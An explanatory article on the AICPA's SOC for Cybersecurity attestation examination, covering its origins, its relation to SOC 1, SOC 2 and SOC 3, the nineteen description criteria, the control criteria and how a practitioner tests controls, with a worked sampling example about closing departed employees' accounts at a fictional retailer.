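# SOC for Cybersecurity: The AICPA's Public, Entity-Wide Security Examination and Its Use for AI Developers

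## What is SOC for Cybersecurity, and why was it created?

SOC for Cybersecurity is a voluntary examination in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on an organization's cybersecurity risk management program, in a report that the organization may publish. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the standards for this kind of work in the United States, introduced it in April 2017. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, the AICPA's name for a family of examinations. The best known is SOC 2, which produces the report that cloud and software companies show their customers. Unlike SOC 2, which is only for companies that provide services to others, SOC for Cybersecurity is open to any organization, including hospitals and AI developers.

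*Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans* (Blanco-Best, 2022), AICPA testimony to a US advisory council on employee benefits, defines the "program" as the policies, processes and controls that management puts in place to protect information and systems from security events, and to detect, respond to and recover from the events that get through. The program is wider than a security department or a set of tools. It is measured against the cybersecurity objectives that management sets for the organization.

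The report has three parts. Management writes a description of the program, following a list of required disclosures that the AICPA calls description criteria. Management also makes a written assertion that the description meets those criteria and that the controls were effective in achieving the cybersecurity objectives. The accountant gives an opinion on the same two points.

### How an attestation examination works

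Attestation is the accounting profession's term for reporting formally on a claim that somebody else is responsible for. *Information for Entity Management*, an appendix to the AICPA's guide for this examination, describes how a "responsible party" other than the accountant makes an assertion, and the accountant, whom the standards call the practitioner, examines it. Similarly, in a financial audit, the company prepares its accounts and the auditor gives an opinion on them. The attestation standards extend this arrangement to other subjects, such as sustainability figures or security controls.

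A practitioner can examine a claim only if there is reason to believe that its subject can be evaluated against criteria that are suitable and available to readers, as the Center for Audit Quality's *The CPA's Role in Addressing Cybersecurity Risk* (2017) explains. "Our security is excellent" fails that condition because "excellent" is undefined, but a claim that certain controls achieved certain objectives, judged against a published benchmark, can meet it. In SOC for Cybersecurity, the benchmark, or control criteria, is usually the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The examination uses only the criteria for security, availability and confidentiality.

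Only an independent, licensed public accounting firm may perform the examination. According to the Center for Audit Quality, a policy organization affiliated with the AICPA, the independence rules resemble those for financial audits. A company's financial auditor may therefore also perform the examination, although a public company's audit committee must approve this in advance. Management is usually both the client and the responsible party, but a company considering an acquisition may also commission an examination of its target.

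It is reasonable to doubt whether accountants are the right people to judge network security. The Center answered that the firms employ security specialists, and that four of the 13 leading information security consultancies in a 2016 ranking by the research company Forrester were accounting firms. This is decent evidence about the largest firms, but little evidence about a small practice offering the same service.

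An examination ends in an opinion given with reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence and the highest available under the attestation standards. A review, the lighter kind of engagement, gives only limited assurance. In an examination, the practitioner collects enough evidence to make a wrong opinion unlikely but does not check every server or every employee's access. Reasonable assurance describes confidence in the opinion and does not guarantee that attackers will fail. The AICPA acknowledged in its *Overview of Cybersecurity Risk Management Reporting Framework* that even an organization with a highly mature program could suffer a material breach and not detect it in time.

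Management's assertion and the practitioner's opinion cover the same two points, but they come from different parties. Management runs the controls, has an interest in the answer and remains accountable for what the report contains, while the practitioner has no stake in the program and relies on evidence from testing it. The framework also lets a company stop short of the full examination. Management may publish only a description, or hire a practitioner to report on the description and the design of the controls without testing whether they worked. If a description or assertion comes without an opinion, the reader has only the company's word for it.

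### The SOC family

Accountants were examining computer controls long before "cybersecurity" was a common term. The Center for Audit Quality's timeline begins in 1974 with an auditing standard on the effects of electronic data processing, and includes SAS 70, the 1992 standard for companies that process data for others. WebTrust, for online commerce, and SysTrust, for system reliability, date from the late 1990s and merged in 2003 into what became the Trust Services Criteria. SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3 followed in 2011. SOC then stood for Service Organization Control, a name too narrow for an examination open to organizations of every kind.

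SOC 1 is for companies whose work feeds into their customers' accounts, such as a payroll processor or a pension plan's record-keeper. The AICPA calls them service organizations. A payroll processor's mistakes can make its customers' financial statements wrong, so the report covers the controls that affect customers' financial reporting. Its readers are the service organization's management, its customers and their auditors. A type 1 report addresses the design of controls on one date. A type 2 report adds an opinion on whether they operated effectively over a period, along with the practitioner's tests and results. Blanco-Best warned that benefit plans misread a clean SOC 1 as a sign that they carry little cybersecurity risk, although the examination does not address the provider's wider security.

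SOC 2 also covers service organizations, but its basic subject is the security of the system behind the service. Management may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. SOC 2 has the same two types as SOC 1, and a type 2 report again lists each test and its result. Use of SOC 2 reports is restricted to customers and prospective customers, business partners, and regulators who know enough about the system to understand that detail. Blanco-Best told the council that people regard SOC 2 as the gold standard for judging suppliers. She was speaking for the body that created it, but its popularity among technology companies makes her claim believable.

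The accounting firm GBQ describes SOC 3 as an optional extension through which a service organization publishes a summary of a completed SOC 2 examination, for instance on its website. The summary leaves out the detailed description of the system and the list of tests. Like SOC 2, SOC 3 covers a system that serves customers.

In its *Comparison of SOC for Supply Chain, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity*, the AICPA assigns SOC for Supply Chain to entities that produce, manufacture or distribute products, so its natural readers are the businesses that depend on those products arriving intact and on time. It is related to SOC for Cybersecurity because the AICPA was already working on guidance about cybersecurity risk in vendor chains and distribution networks when it first proposed the cybersecurity examination.

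SOC for Cybersecurity drops the requirement that the organization serve or supply others. According to the AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the examination is open to "any type of organization" and usually covers an entity-wide program, although management may narrow the scope to one unit or system. The intended readers are management, directors, analysts, investors and anyone else whose decisions might depend on the organization's security. Because the report serves such a broad audience, it gives less detail. The 2017 edition of the guide, *Reporting on an Entity's Cybersecurity Risk Management Program and Controls*, excludes business partners who need to understand specific controls, for example because their own systems connect to the organization's. For them, a type 2 SOC 2 report, where one exists, is more useful.

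### What was missing before 2017

In 2016, a shareholder who wanted to know whether a retail chain could protect its customers' card numbers would have learned little from its audited accounts. An auditor of financial statements looks at the systems that hold financial data and at the controls over access to them. The Center for Audit Quality pointed out that attackers usually come in through the outer perimeter and the internal network, which such audits tend to leave out. If thieves copy personal records but take no money, the theft may have no direct effect on the accounts, and the auditor may have little to do about it. The warnings about cyber risk in the company's annual report offered little independent assurance either. When such a warning appears outside the financial statements, the auditor reads it for inconsistencies with those statements but has no duty to corroborate it.

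A SOC 2 report would not have filled this gap either. SOC 2 covers service organizations, so it would not apply to a shoe retailer, and its reports are meant for readers who know the system, such as customers, rather than for shareholders. The retailer might have hired a consultant, but the findings would normally have gone to management. It might also have said that it followed a published security framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the international standard ISO 27001. But Chris Halterman of EY, who chaired the AICPA's cybersecurity working group, complained in the Journal of Accountancy's *New path proposed for CPAs in cyber risk management* (2016) that the many frameworks, and differing preferences among them, had "created a chaotic environment" for organizations trying to explain themselves.

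Boards could use better information to oversee the program and judge the managers who run it, as they have to do, and investors want to know about risks that could lower a company's value. In Blanco-Best's examples of business partners, a customer might use the report to decide whether it needs a second supplier, and a lender might use it to decide how much credit to extend. The AICPA also hoped that one report for everybody would cut the number of separate information requests companies have to answer.

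The remedy was a common language. The AICPA called the framework "almost akin" to US GAAP or the international IFRS, the accounting rules that make companies' accounts comparable. The likeness is only partial, because the framework is best at standardizing how companies describe their security programs. Companies that report under GAAP measure their revenue by the same rules. In a SOC for Cybersecurity examination, companies describe their programs under the same headings, but each sets its own objectives and may choose its own control criteria, including the NIST framework or ISO 27001 and 27002 if they suit the engagement. The Center for Audit Quality listed both comparability and flexibility for management among the framework's aims, and the two are in tension.

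It is harder to establish how much demand there was for such a report. The AICPA's overview refers to directors and senior managers who had begun to ask for independent reports on their programs, but it doesn't give a number. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine, cited a 2015 survey of holders of the CGMA, a management accounting credential, in which more than 95% said that their companies were concerned about cyberattacks. *A new cybersecurity risk management reporting framework for management and CPAs* (2017), in the same magazine, put the share that was moderately or significantly concerned at 68%. These figures measure concern, and a company can be very concerned about attacks and still see no reason to pay an accountant for a public opinion. Nearly everyone who described the demand in print belonged to the profession that would be selling the service.

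### From the exposure drafts to the current guide

The AICPA published its proposal on 19 September 2016 as two exposure drafts, which were open for public comment until 5 December. One contained the new description criteria. The other revised the existing Trust Services Criteria so that practitioners could use them for both SOC 2 and the new examination. In its comment letter, PwC, one of the largest accounting firms, supported the revision and its closer fit with a widely used model of internal control. But it warned that, with shared criteria, people might confuse a cybersecurity engagement with a SOC 2 engagement unless the AICPA clearly distinguished the two.

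The AICPA published the final criteria on 26 April 2017. Susan Coffey, its executive in charge of public practice, said in the NJCPA's *New AICPA Cybersecurity Risk Management Reporting Framework Explained* (2017) that cybersecurity experts, regulators and senior leaders of organizations and firms had informed the work, and that the AICPA had considered what board members, analysts, investors and business partners needed to know. The practitioners' guide followed on 23 May and has less authority than the attestation standards. In its preface, the AICPA classifies the guide as an interpretive publication, a set of recommendations for applying those standards. Practitioners must consider these recommendations when they plan and perform an engagement.

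In January 2018 the AICPA published a paper comparing SOC for Cybersecurity with SOC 2. The accounting firm Baker Tilly summarized the paper for clients in *AICPA releases System and Organization Controls (SOC) for Cybersecurity guidance*, explaining that a SOC 2 description covers the five components of a system (infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data), while a SOC for Cybersecurity description covers nine aspects of a program, from the nature of the business to the monitoring of controls. An organization could choose either examination, or both if it had both kinds of reader.

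CPA Canada, the national body for Canadian accountants, adapted the guide to Canadian standards. It offers the adaptation in *Reporting on an entity's cybersecurity risk management program* as a non-authoritative resource for what it calls a reasonable assurance engagement. The criteria are still the American ones from April 2017, which Canadian practitioners may use, though no Canadian rule requires them to.

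Later editions have changed the details more than the design. The AICPA's *Reporting on an Entity's Cybersecurity Risk Management Program and Controls* (2024) incorporates two amendments to the attestation standards, one on materiality and one on direct examinations, in which the practitioner measures the subject instead of relying on the responsible party's measurement. It pairs the description criteria with the 2017 Trust Services Criteria and their 2022 "points of focus", which are notes that help readers apply each criterion. The AICPA's topic page, *SOC for Cybersecurity*, still describes the engagement as new.

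More of the standards and criteria behind the examination are now under revision. In February and March 2026, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed changes to the attestation standards. In October, the AICPA proposed new Trust Services Criteria, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Practitioners normally use the same criteria to examine cybersecurity programs, so a final version would probably change SOC for Cybersecurity too. In November, the AICPA proposed updates to the criteria for how service organizations describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The cybersecurity examination has its own description criteria in a separate document, DC section 100.

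## What must management disclose about its security program?

DC section 100 contains nineteen description criteria in nine categories. Each criterion is a topic that management must cover in its description, such as the types of sensitive information the organization holds or the way its board oversees security. The AICPA (2022) explained in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, that the drafters had studied existing security frameworks, including those for payment cards and American health records.

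The description criteria govern what a company discloses about its security program and leave the company to decide how to run the program. A company with a weak program can still meet them. For example, a company whose directors discuss security once every two years could satisfy the criterion on board oversight by describing that arrangement accurately. The control criteria cover whether the arrangement is adequate. The Center for Audit Quality's *Cybersecurity* (2017) presents the description as the context readers need to understand the conclusions of management and the accountant.

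Management may use criteria other than the AICPA's. The Center calls the AICPA's criteria one suitable set, and the AICPA's model accountant's report leaves a blank for the name of the criteria. To be suitable under the attestation standards, any substitute must be relevant, free from bias, measurable and complete. Criteria are complete if a description that follows them would not omit anything likely to affect readers' decisions. Anyone who opens a free account can download the AICPA's criteria from AICPA & CIMA's *Get description criteria for a cybersecurity risk management program* (2023).

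### The business and the information at risk

The first criterion, DC1, covers the nature of the organization's business and operations, including its principal products or services and how it distributes them. The AICPA's *Description Criteria for Use in the Cybersecurity Risk Management Examination* gives implementation guidance for each criterion, listing factors to consider when deciding how much to disclose. For DC1, these include the main markets, their locations and any changes in them. A company with several businesses should also consider explaining how important each one is and how management determined that, for instance by revenue.

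A shoe retailer might write that it sells through 200 shops in two countries and through a website that brings in a third of its revenue. These details help a reader weigh what comes later in the report. An attack that takes the website down for a week would be serious for this retailer but only a nuisance for one that uses its website as a catalogue.

DC2 covers the principal types of sensitive information that the organization creates, collects, transmits, uses or stores. The retailer would list its customers' card numbers and addresses and its employees' records. It might also list unreleased designs and the prices it pays suppliers, because DC2 includes information the company itself creates. An AI developer would list its model weights for the same reason.

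The wording of DC2 also limits what a reader will learn. Management has to name types of information, so it can disclose that it holds card numbers without revealing how many or where. It has to name only the principal types, and it makes the first judgment about which those are. If the retailer leaves its designs off the list, DC2 will not prompt a reader to look for an objective that protects them or to ask whether the controls cover the designers' computers. Anyone reading the report with a particular asset in mind should check DC2 first.

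### The cybersecurity objectives

Under DC3, management discloses its principal cybersecurity objectives, which fall under four headings. Availability means people can use systems and data when they need them. Confidentiality means only authorized people can see sensitive information. Integrity of data means nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it. Integrity of processing means systems do their work correctly, such as charging a customer who buys one pair of shoes for one pair.

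DC4 covers how the organization establishes, maintains and approves its cybersecurity objectives to support its wider aims. A reader should be able to tell from this disclosure whether the board approved the objectives or the security department set them on its own.

The company's cybersecurity objectives affect the rest of the report more than anything else management discloses, because the practitioner judges the controls by whether they achieved those objectives. A company with undemanding objectives can achieve them with modest controls. The objectives also determine which incidents management has to disclose.

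The equivalent disclosure in a SOC 2 report tends to be more specific. DC section 200, the AICPA's 2018 description criteria for SOC 2, calls for service organizations to disclose their principal commitments to customers. Examples in its guidance include the hours when a system will be available, the encryption standard for stored customer data, and a promise to answer requests for access to personal data within ten working days. These commitments usually come from contracts, service agreements or published policies, so a customer can compare the description with its own copy of the document.

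The AICPA's letter to the SEC described cybersecurity objectives as following from an organization's operational, reporting and compliance requirements, so laws and contracts supply some of them. A retailer that accepts cards, for example, has little choice about protecting card numbers. Management has much more freedom over information that no law or contract covers. DC3's wording does not require numbers or dates, so an objective as general as "protect confidential information from unauthorized access" would seem to meet it.

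Management may also leave out objectives that are not "principal". DC section 200 shows how the AICPA uses that word for SOC 2. A service organization that has promised one customer better availability than the rest ordinarily omits that promise from its description, because few other readers care about it. That customer has to ask separately whether the company kept the promise. If management applies the word the same way under DC3, the public description could omit a special commitment to a single partner without being defective.

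### Risk factors and the past year's incidents

DC5 covers the factors that significantly affect inherent risk, the risk an organization faces before it does anything to reduce it. Management describes its technologies, how its systems connect, its service providers and its delivery channels. It also describes relevant characteristics of the organization and its users, and changes during the period, both inside the company and in its environment. The retailer might disclose that its shops run on an old payment system and that seasonal staff log in to it every December. It might also disclose that in June it bought a competitor whose network it has not yet merged with its own, which can help a reader judge risk more than several pages on policy.

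DC6 is the only one of the nineteen criteria that requires management to report specific security incidents. It covers incidents that the organization identified during the twelve months before the end of the period the description covers and that caused a "significant impairment of the entity's achievement of its cybersecurity objectives". For each one, management discloses its nature, timing, extent or effect, and disposition, meaning how the matter ended.

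Whether an incident falls inside the window depends on when it was discovered. Suppose the retailer's period ends on 31 December 2025. If intruders entered its network in 2023 and staff found them in February 2025, the incident falls inside the window. If staff found them in November 2024 and spent all of 2025 repairing the damage, it falls outside, at least on the wording of DC6. Management cannot disclose an intrusion that nobody has noticed.

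The other condition excludes most of what a security team deals with. Security staff see a constant stream of events, such as blocked emails and failed logins. They investigate some and decide that a few are incidents that need a response. Another criterion, DC13, covers the thresholds for that decision. Only incidents that significantly impair the objectives appear in the public description.

This makes the DC6 threshold depend on what management wrote under DC3. If thieves copy two million card numbers from the retailer, they have plainly impaired its objective of keeping customers' data confidential. If they copy next season's designs, the answer depends on whether the retailer's objectives cover designs. DC6 also sets no figure for "significant." DC section 200 suggests that management may need to add a note on important interpretations it has made, such as the meaning of "security event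 or incident." Such a note would be valuable under DC6 because it would show readers the threshold management used.

Unlike DC6, the SEC's rule for public companies bases incident disclosure on materiality, meaning whether the incident would matter to a reasonable investor. According to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*, a law firm's summary of the final rule, a company must describe an incident within four business days of determining that it is material. A theft of research data might defeat a company's security objectives without affecting its finances much, so DC6 would apply and the SEC's rule might not. DC6 also covers private companies, but only those that choose to undergo the examination, and their readers may not learn of an incident for many months.

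When the SEC's rule was still a proposal, the AICPA wrote that the two definitions of a reportable incident were similar. It also asked the SEC for guidance on how to add up several incidents that are minor on their own, and on how a company should treat an incident at one of its service providers. The wording of DC6 does not settle either question. A retailer that suffers five small thefts in a year, or whose payroll provider loses the retailer's employee records, has to decide for itself whether it has something to disclose.

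A description that lists no incidents therefore means only that management knew of no incident identified in those twelve months that it judged serious enough to defeat its own objectives.

### Governance, risk assessment, communications and monitoring

The next ten criteria cover how people run the program, and the first four of these concern governance. DC7 covers how the organization establishes, maintains and communicates integrity and ethical values, which matter to security because many of the people who could do the most damage already have access to its systems. The criterion probably draws partly on the internal control framework of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which companies commonly use for their financial controls and whose approach the AICPA followed in drafting. DC8 covers the board's oversight of the program, and DC9 covers who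 is accountable for security and to whom they report. DC10 covers how the organization hires and develops competent employees and contractors, and how it holds them to their security responsibilities.

The governance criteria are much less specific than the questions in the SEC's 2022 proposal. The SEC wanted to know whether the whole board or a committee was responsible for cybersecurity, how often it discussed the subject, whether the company had a chief information security officer, and what expertise that person had. The AICPA matched these questions to DC8, DC9 and two of the monitoring criteria, which cover the same subjects in less detail. DC8, for example, is a single phrase about the process for board oversight. Management could answer it with a page on committees and meeting dates or with a few general sentences, so the implementation guidance and the practitioner have to determine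 how much detail is enough.

Two criteria cover risk assessment. DC11 covers how the organization identifies security risks and changes that could significantly affect the program, and how it assesses what those risks mean for its objectives. DC12 covers risks from vendors and business partners. Under DC12, the retailer would explain how it vets and monitors the company that hosts its website, but it would not have to list all its suppliers. The AICPA also matched DC11 to an SEC question about whether a company uses outside assessors or consultants. DC11 itself does not mention outsiders, however, so a reader may not learn whether an independent team has ever tried to break in.

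Of the two criteria on communications, DC13 covers communication within the organization, including security objectives, responsibilities, and the thresholds for escalating events. DC14 covers communication with external parties about matters that affect the program, which for the retailer might include how it would tell its banks about stolen card numbers.

Monitoring also has two criteria. DC15 covers how the organization evaluates, continuously or at intervals, whether its key controls are working. DC16 covers how it evaluates threats, vulnerabilities and control deficiencies and promptly reports them to the people who must fix them, including management and the board where appropriate. AICPA & CIMA's *Cybersecurity risk management reporting framework*, a summary of the nine categories, describes this category as including information about the corrective actions taken when the organization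 finds such problems, but DC16 itself covers only the process for evaluating and reporting them.

Nine of these ten criteria concern processes, including how the organization looks for weaknesses and who hears about them. The retailer could satisfy DC15 by explaining that it tests its backups every quarter, without disclosing that the last test failed. The failure might still affect the practitioner's opinion on the controls, but these criteria alone would not require management to disclose it.

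### Control processes

The last category is about the defenses themselves. DC17 covers how the organization chooses its response to the risks it has assessed, including how it designs and implements controls. DC18 covers its IT infrastructure and the characteristics of its network architecture. The retailer might explain that its shops' payment terminals sit on a separate network from the office computers, and that an outside provider runs the servers behind its website.

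DC19, the longest of the nineteen criteria, covers the key security policies and processes. Management must describe how it prevents deliberate and accidental security events, and how it detects events, responds to incidents and recovers from them. It must also describe how it keeps enough processing capacity to continue operating during a disruption, and how it deals with environmental events such as floods, including its use of backups. For confidential information, it must explain how it identifies the information, how long it keeps it and how it destroys it.

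The prevention part of DC19 covers most of the security measures an outsider would think of first, such as passwords, encryption and limits on who can copy a file. The AICPA describes prevention in one line and does not list particular measures, because it decided to let organizations of all kinds use the same criteria. As a result, two companies with very different defenses can write passages on prevention that look much alike.

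### How much detail is enough?

Management has to tell the public enough to be useful without telling attackers how to get in. The Center for Audit Quality's *Help Shape the AICPA's Cybersecurity Risk Management Initiative* (2016) records that the AICPA's consultation that year let commenters list any proposed criterion that would increase the risk of a security event by requiring disclosure. The AICPA's later letter to the SEC quotes the practitioners' guide, which says disclosures should not be so detailed that they make a hostile party more likely to exploit a vulnerability.

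Management also has some freedom in how it uses the guidance beside each criterion. The 2016 draft called this guidance "points of focus". Management had to give information about each criterion, but it could skip points that did not suit its circumstances and consider others instead. In the final text, the AICPA presents the guidance as factors to consider when making judgments, which gives management similar freedom.

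The AICPA's clearest account of what makes a description inadequate is in DC section 200, which applies to SOC 2. The same AICPA committee is responsible for the SOC for Cybersecurity criteria, so the section is a reasonable guide to how the committee thinks, although SOC 2 has better-informed readers. A SOC 2 description must cover each relevant criterion and must not accidentally or intentionally omit or distort information likely to affect readers' decisions. It must not imply that the company has technology that does not exist or performs controls that it does not perform, and it must not contain claims that cannot be evaluated objectively. The AICPA's example of such claims is advertising puffery, which would rule out a phrase like "world-class security."

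Management and the practitioner both have to decide which omissions and misstatements are material. An omission or misstatement is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. In financial accounts, materiality often starts from an amount of money, but a description of a security program is mostly words, so the judgment is mainly qualitative. Among other things, management considers whether the level of detail is likely to be meaningful to readers. In the AICPA's example, a service organization discovers that its description leaves out a principal commitment to comply with the European Union's data protection law, and management amends the description because the omission could influence customers.

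The readers of a SOC for Cybersecurity report include investors and members of the public, so the same test should work a little differently. They do not need the model number of a firewall, and leaving it out harms nobody. But suppose the retailer writes that it monitors its network around the clock, when it monitors the head office and not the shops. Leaving out the gap in the shops would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether card payments there were safe.

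The hardest case is a serious weakness that the company has found but not yet fixed. A precise account would help attackers, and silence might mislead investors. DC section 200 partly resolves this, because its disclosures are meant to help readers understand the nature of the risks and their effect if they materialize. The retailer could disclose, without naming the software, that its older shops depend on payment software it is replacing and that a successful attack could expose card numbers. In some cases, management will not be able to explain the risk without helping attackers, and a company that wants to hide a weakness for other reasons can then cite security as a legitimate reason. The reader has to trust that the practitioner saw the missing detail and agreed that it could be left out.

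Events after the end of the period can also require disclosure. DC section 200 lists them as a possible addition to the description, depending on their nature and significance. If the same approach applies to SOC for Cybersecurity, a report on the previous calendar year might have to include a major breach in January, even though the breach falls outside the DC6 window.

### The XYZ Manufacturing report

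The AICPA's *Illustrative Cybersecurity Risk Management Report* shows companies what a finished report looks like. It covers a fictional company, XYZ Manufacturing, from 1 January to 31 December 20X1. Management's assertion comes first, followed by the independent accountant's report and then the description of the program. The illustration has no authority, so companies do not have to copy it.

The description is a narrative, closer in form to the business section of a company's annual report than to the tables of controls and test results in a type 2 SOC 2 report. XYZ's choice of a full calendar year makes the incident disclosure easy to follow, because DC6 covers the same twelve months as the report. If XYZ had reported only on July to December, the opinion on its controls would have covered six months, but DC6 would still have covered the whole year.

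Within the limits on detail, our shoe retailer might explain under DC18 and DC19 that it separates its payment network from its office network, that staff need a second form of identification to log in from outside, and that a security team reviews alerts day and night. It would leave out network addresses, software versions and the rules that trigger an alert. An investor could learn from this that the company takes some sensible precautions, but a security engineer who wanted to know how many systems lack the second form of identification might well find nothing about it.

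### Management as author of its own account

Management chooses the objectives, decides which information is principal and which incidents were significant, and writes the description. A skeptic could fairly object that the company is setting the terms of its own examination. Because the company may publish the result, it also has an obvious motive to choose terms that are easy to meet.

In the AICPA's examination, the practitioner evaluates management's description and objectives as well as the controls. The Center for Audit Quality explained in 2016 that the accountant's opinion would address whether the description was complete and accurate. O'Reilly's table of contents for the practitioners' guide includes materiality, procedures for gathering evidence about the description, and whether the description is "misstated or otherwise misleading". The practitioner must also consider whether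 the objectives are suitable.

This is a good answer to the objection that management could lie or leave out something important. The criteria also let the practitioner, and any careful reader, check one disclosure against another. If the retailer lists card numbers under DC2 but has no confidentiality objective that covers them under DC3, the gap is visible. If it discloses under DC5 that it has bought a competitor, a reader can look for signs that the risk assessment under DC11 took the purchase into account.

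Management's objectives can be complete but still lenient. A company can promise to protect every important type of information yet aim only to keep out ordinary criminals, even if its main threat is a foreign intelligence service. None of the nineteen criteria expressly requires management to name the kinds of attacker it is trying to stop. The AICPA's letter to the SEC refers to organizations reducing risks to "acceptable levels", and management is the first to decide what is acceptable. A practitioner can challenge a plainly unsuitable objective, but it is probably harder to tell a client that a reasonable objective should be more ambitious.

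There is a case for letting management choose its own security objectives. A shoe shop and a bank should not have the same ones, and the AICPA would have had trouble writing a single standard for both. Publishing the objectives also lets readers disagree with them. But this works only if the objectives are specific. A lender who reads that a retailer aims to restore card payments within four hours of an attack can decide whether that is good enough. If the retailer writes only that it aims to "maintain the availability of critical systems", the lender cannot tell whether it means four hours or four weeks.

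## What does the accountant test, and what does the opinion mean?

The practitioner has to consider management's objectives before testing any controls, because an unsuitable objective can be a reason to decline the engagement. The AICPA's practitioners' guide covers accepting and planning the engagement, performing it, and forming the opinion, in that order.

### Accepting the engagement

The AICPA's *Subject Index* to the guide lists matters the practitioner settles when accepting an engagement, including whether the criteria and objectives are suitable and whether management has a reasonable basis for its assertion. To have that basis, management must have assessed its own controls. If the shoe retailer's managers have never checked whether their backups work, they have no grounds for asserting that they do, and they can't use the accountant's later tests as a substitute.

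Many problems come to light before the examination. Accountants may work as consultants who help management develop its description and assess whether it is ready for an examination, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A firm that does both jobs must avoid making decisions for management that it will later examine. A company that does badly in a readiness assessment can fix its controls or decide against an examination without outsiders finding out. Published opinions therefore probably come from the better-prepared companies.

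The practitioner also asks for management's written assertion. If the client runs the program but refuses to provide one, the practitioner should normally withdraw. This prevents a company from commissioning an opinion on its security without making any claim about it.

### The control criteria

An objective describes a result, such as keeping customers' card numbers confidential. Control criteria describe the kinds of controls a company needs to achieve it. They usually come from the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). It starts from the 17 principles in COSO's internal control framework, which cover topics such as ethics, risk assessment and monitoring, and adds criteria on access, system operations, changes to systems and the risks from disruptions and vendors. The security category uses only these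 "common criteria", while availability and confidentiality each add a few more.

According to the AICPA, an examination of a whole organization would normally leave out processing integrity because most organizations have too many systems, so practitioners usually assess it one system or function at a time. This scope differs slightly from that of the description, where management may list objectives for the integrity of processing under DC3. The security criteria partly cover those objectives, since they extend to incorrect processing and unauthorized changes to information.

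Many of the criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In SOC 2, these objectives are mainly the company's commitments to its customers, while in SOC for Cybersecurity they are the cybersecurity objectives in management's description. For example, the availability category sets no minimum level of performance, so the practitioner judges a retailer's recovery controls against the retailer's own target for restoring card payments.

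Each criterion comes with points of focus, which are notes on its important characteristics. One access criterion covers removing users' credentials when they are no longer authorized to have them, and one of its points of focus is a periodic review of who still has credentials. Management may adapt a point of focus or consider something else instead, and the AICPA does not require anyone to assess whether a company has addressed each one. The retailer could skip the periodic review and still meet the criterion if its other controls removed credentials reliably. The criterion sets no deadline for removal, so the company's own policy sets the number of hours.

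Baker Tilly explains that a company using the Trust Services Criteria must address security, availability and confidentiality together. The attestation standards treat these criteria as suitable because they come from a body designated by the AICPA's governing council. If management chooses the NIST framework or ISO 27001 instead, the practitioner has to judge whether those criteria are suitable.

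That judgment can be difficult because the NIST framework is a catalogue of desirable outcomes, and each organization decides how far to pursue them. Management might have to define its targets more precisely before an accountant could test against them. An accountant's opinion based on ISO 27001 would also differ from an ISO certificate, which a certification body issues. A reader comparing two companies' reports should first check which control criteria each one used.

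### Two subjects, two opinions

The AICPA's *Forming the Opinion and Preparing the Practitioner's Report*, a chapter of the guide, calls the description and the effectiveness of the controls "distinct but complementary" subjects. The practitioner gives an opinion on each because one can be satisfactory when the other is not. If the retailer openly describes an old payment system with poor defenses, the description could be accurate even though the controls are ineffective. If its controls work well but the description leaves out a serious theft that management should have disclosed under DC6, the criterion on past incidents, the controls might deserve a favorable opinion and the description might not.

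Some failures affect both subjects. If the description includes a promise to remove former employees' access within a day but removal often takes a month, the control isn't working and the description is wrong. Management could correct the description by disclosing the delay, but the control still wouldn't work.

### Assessing risk and testing the controls

A practitioner cannot examine everything, so the work starts with assessing where the description is most likely to be wrong and where a control failure would matter most. Accountants call this assessing the risk of material misstatement. For the retailer, that risk is probably higher in the network of the competitor it bought in June than in the head office's well-established systems, so the practitioner would plan more tests of that network. Management's own risk assessment is a useful starting point, but it is also part of the program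 under examination, and a practitioner who follows it too closely can miss the same risks management missed.

The practitioner first tests a control's design by asking whether it would do its job if staff carried it out exactly as written. A company that checks for former employees' accounts once a year has a badly designed control even if it never misses a check. The practitioner also confirms that the company has actually put the control in place.

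To test a control's operation, practitioners check whether people and systems applied it consistently during the period. They ask staff what they do, watch them do it, inspect the resulting records and sometimes repeat the work themselves. Asking is the weakest method because an employee may describe how the procedure should work rather than how it does. For an automated control, such as software that locks an account after ten failed logins, a few tests may be enough if the company controls changes to the software. For a task that people perform hundreds of times a year, practitioners test a sample.

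The examination evaluates the company's controls and need not include an attempt to break into its systems. The practitioner may read the results of a penetration test, in which specialists attack those systems with the company's permission.

### A worked example: 600 departures and two late removals

The figures in this example are fictional. Suppose 600 people with computer accounts left the retailer during the year. Its policy is to close each account within 24 hours of the person's last day.

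The practitioner takes a list of departures from the personnel records, because the IT department's log of closed accounts would omit any account that nobody closed. After checking that the list is complete, the practitioner picks 60 names at random from across the year and compares each person's last day of work with the time when their account was closed.

Fifty-eight accounts closed on time and two closed late. One of the late accounts belonged to a shop assistant, whose login to the stockroom system stayed open for three days. The other belonged to a network administrator, who kept remote access for 41 days.

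Auditors call these cases deviations. Two out of 60 is 3.3%, which suggests about 20 late removals among the 600 departures. But the sample may understate the true rate, which, with 90% confidence, could be as high as roughly 8.6%, or about 50 departures. The sample would support relying on the control if the practitioner had decided beforehand to tolerate a rate of 10%, but not if the limit were 5%. The practitioner sets that limit by judgment, so two competent firms could reach different conclusions from the same sample.

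A sample of 60 with no deviations would also have left some doubt, because the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3.8%, which is still more than 20 late removals. If one account out of the 600 had stayed open, the practitioner would have had only a one-in-ten chance of picking it. Sampling works well for estimating how often a routine control fails, but it is likely to miss a single dangerous exception.

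The accountant then works out what the deviations mean. The shop assistant's account gave access only to stock levels, and the deviation occurred because a manager sent the form late. The administrator's account is much more serious because it could reach the payment network. The retailer also has a second control that should have caught the mistake, a monthly comparison of open accounts with personnel records. The administrator's account stayed open for 41 days, so at least one comparison must have missed it.

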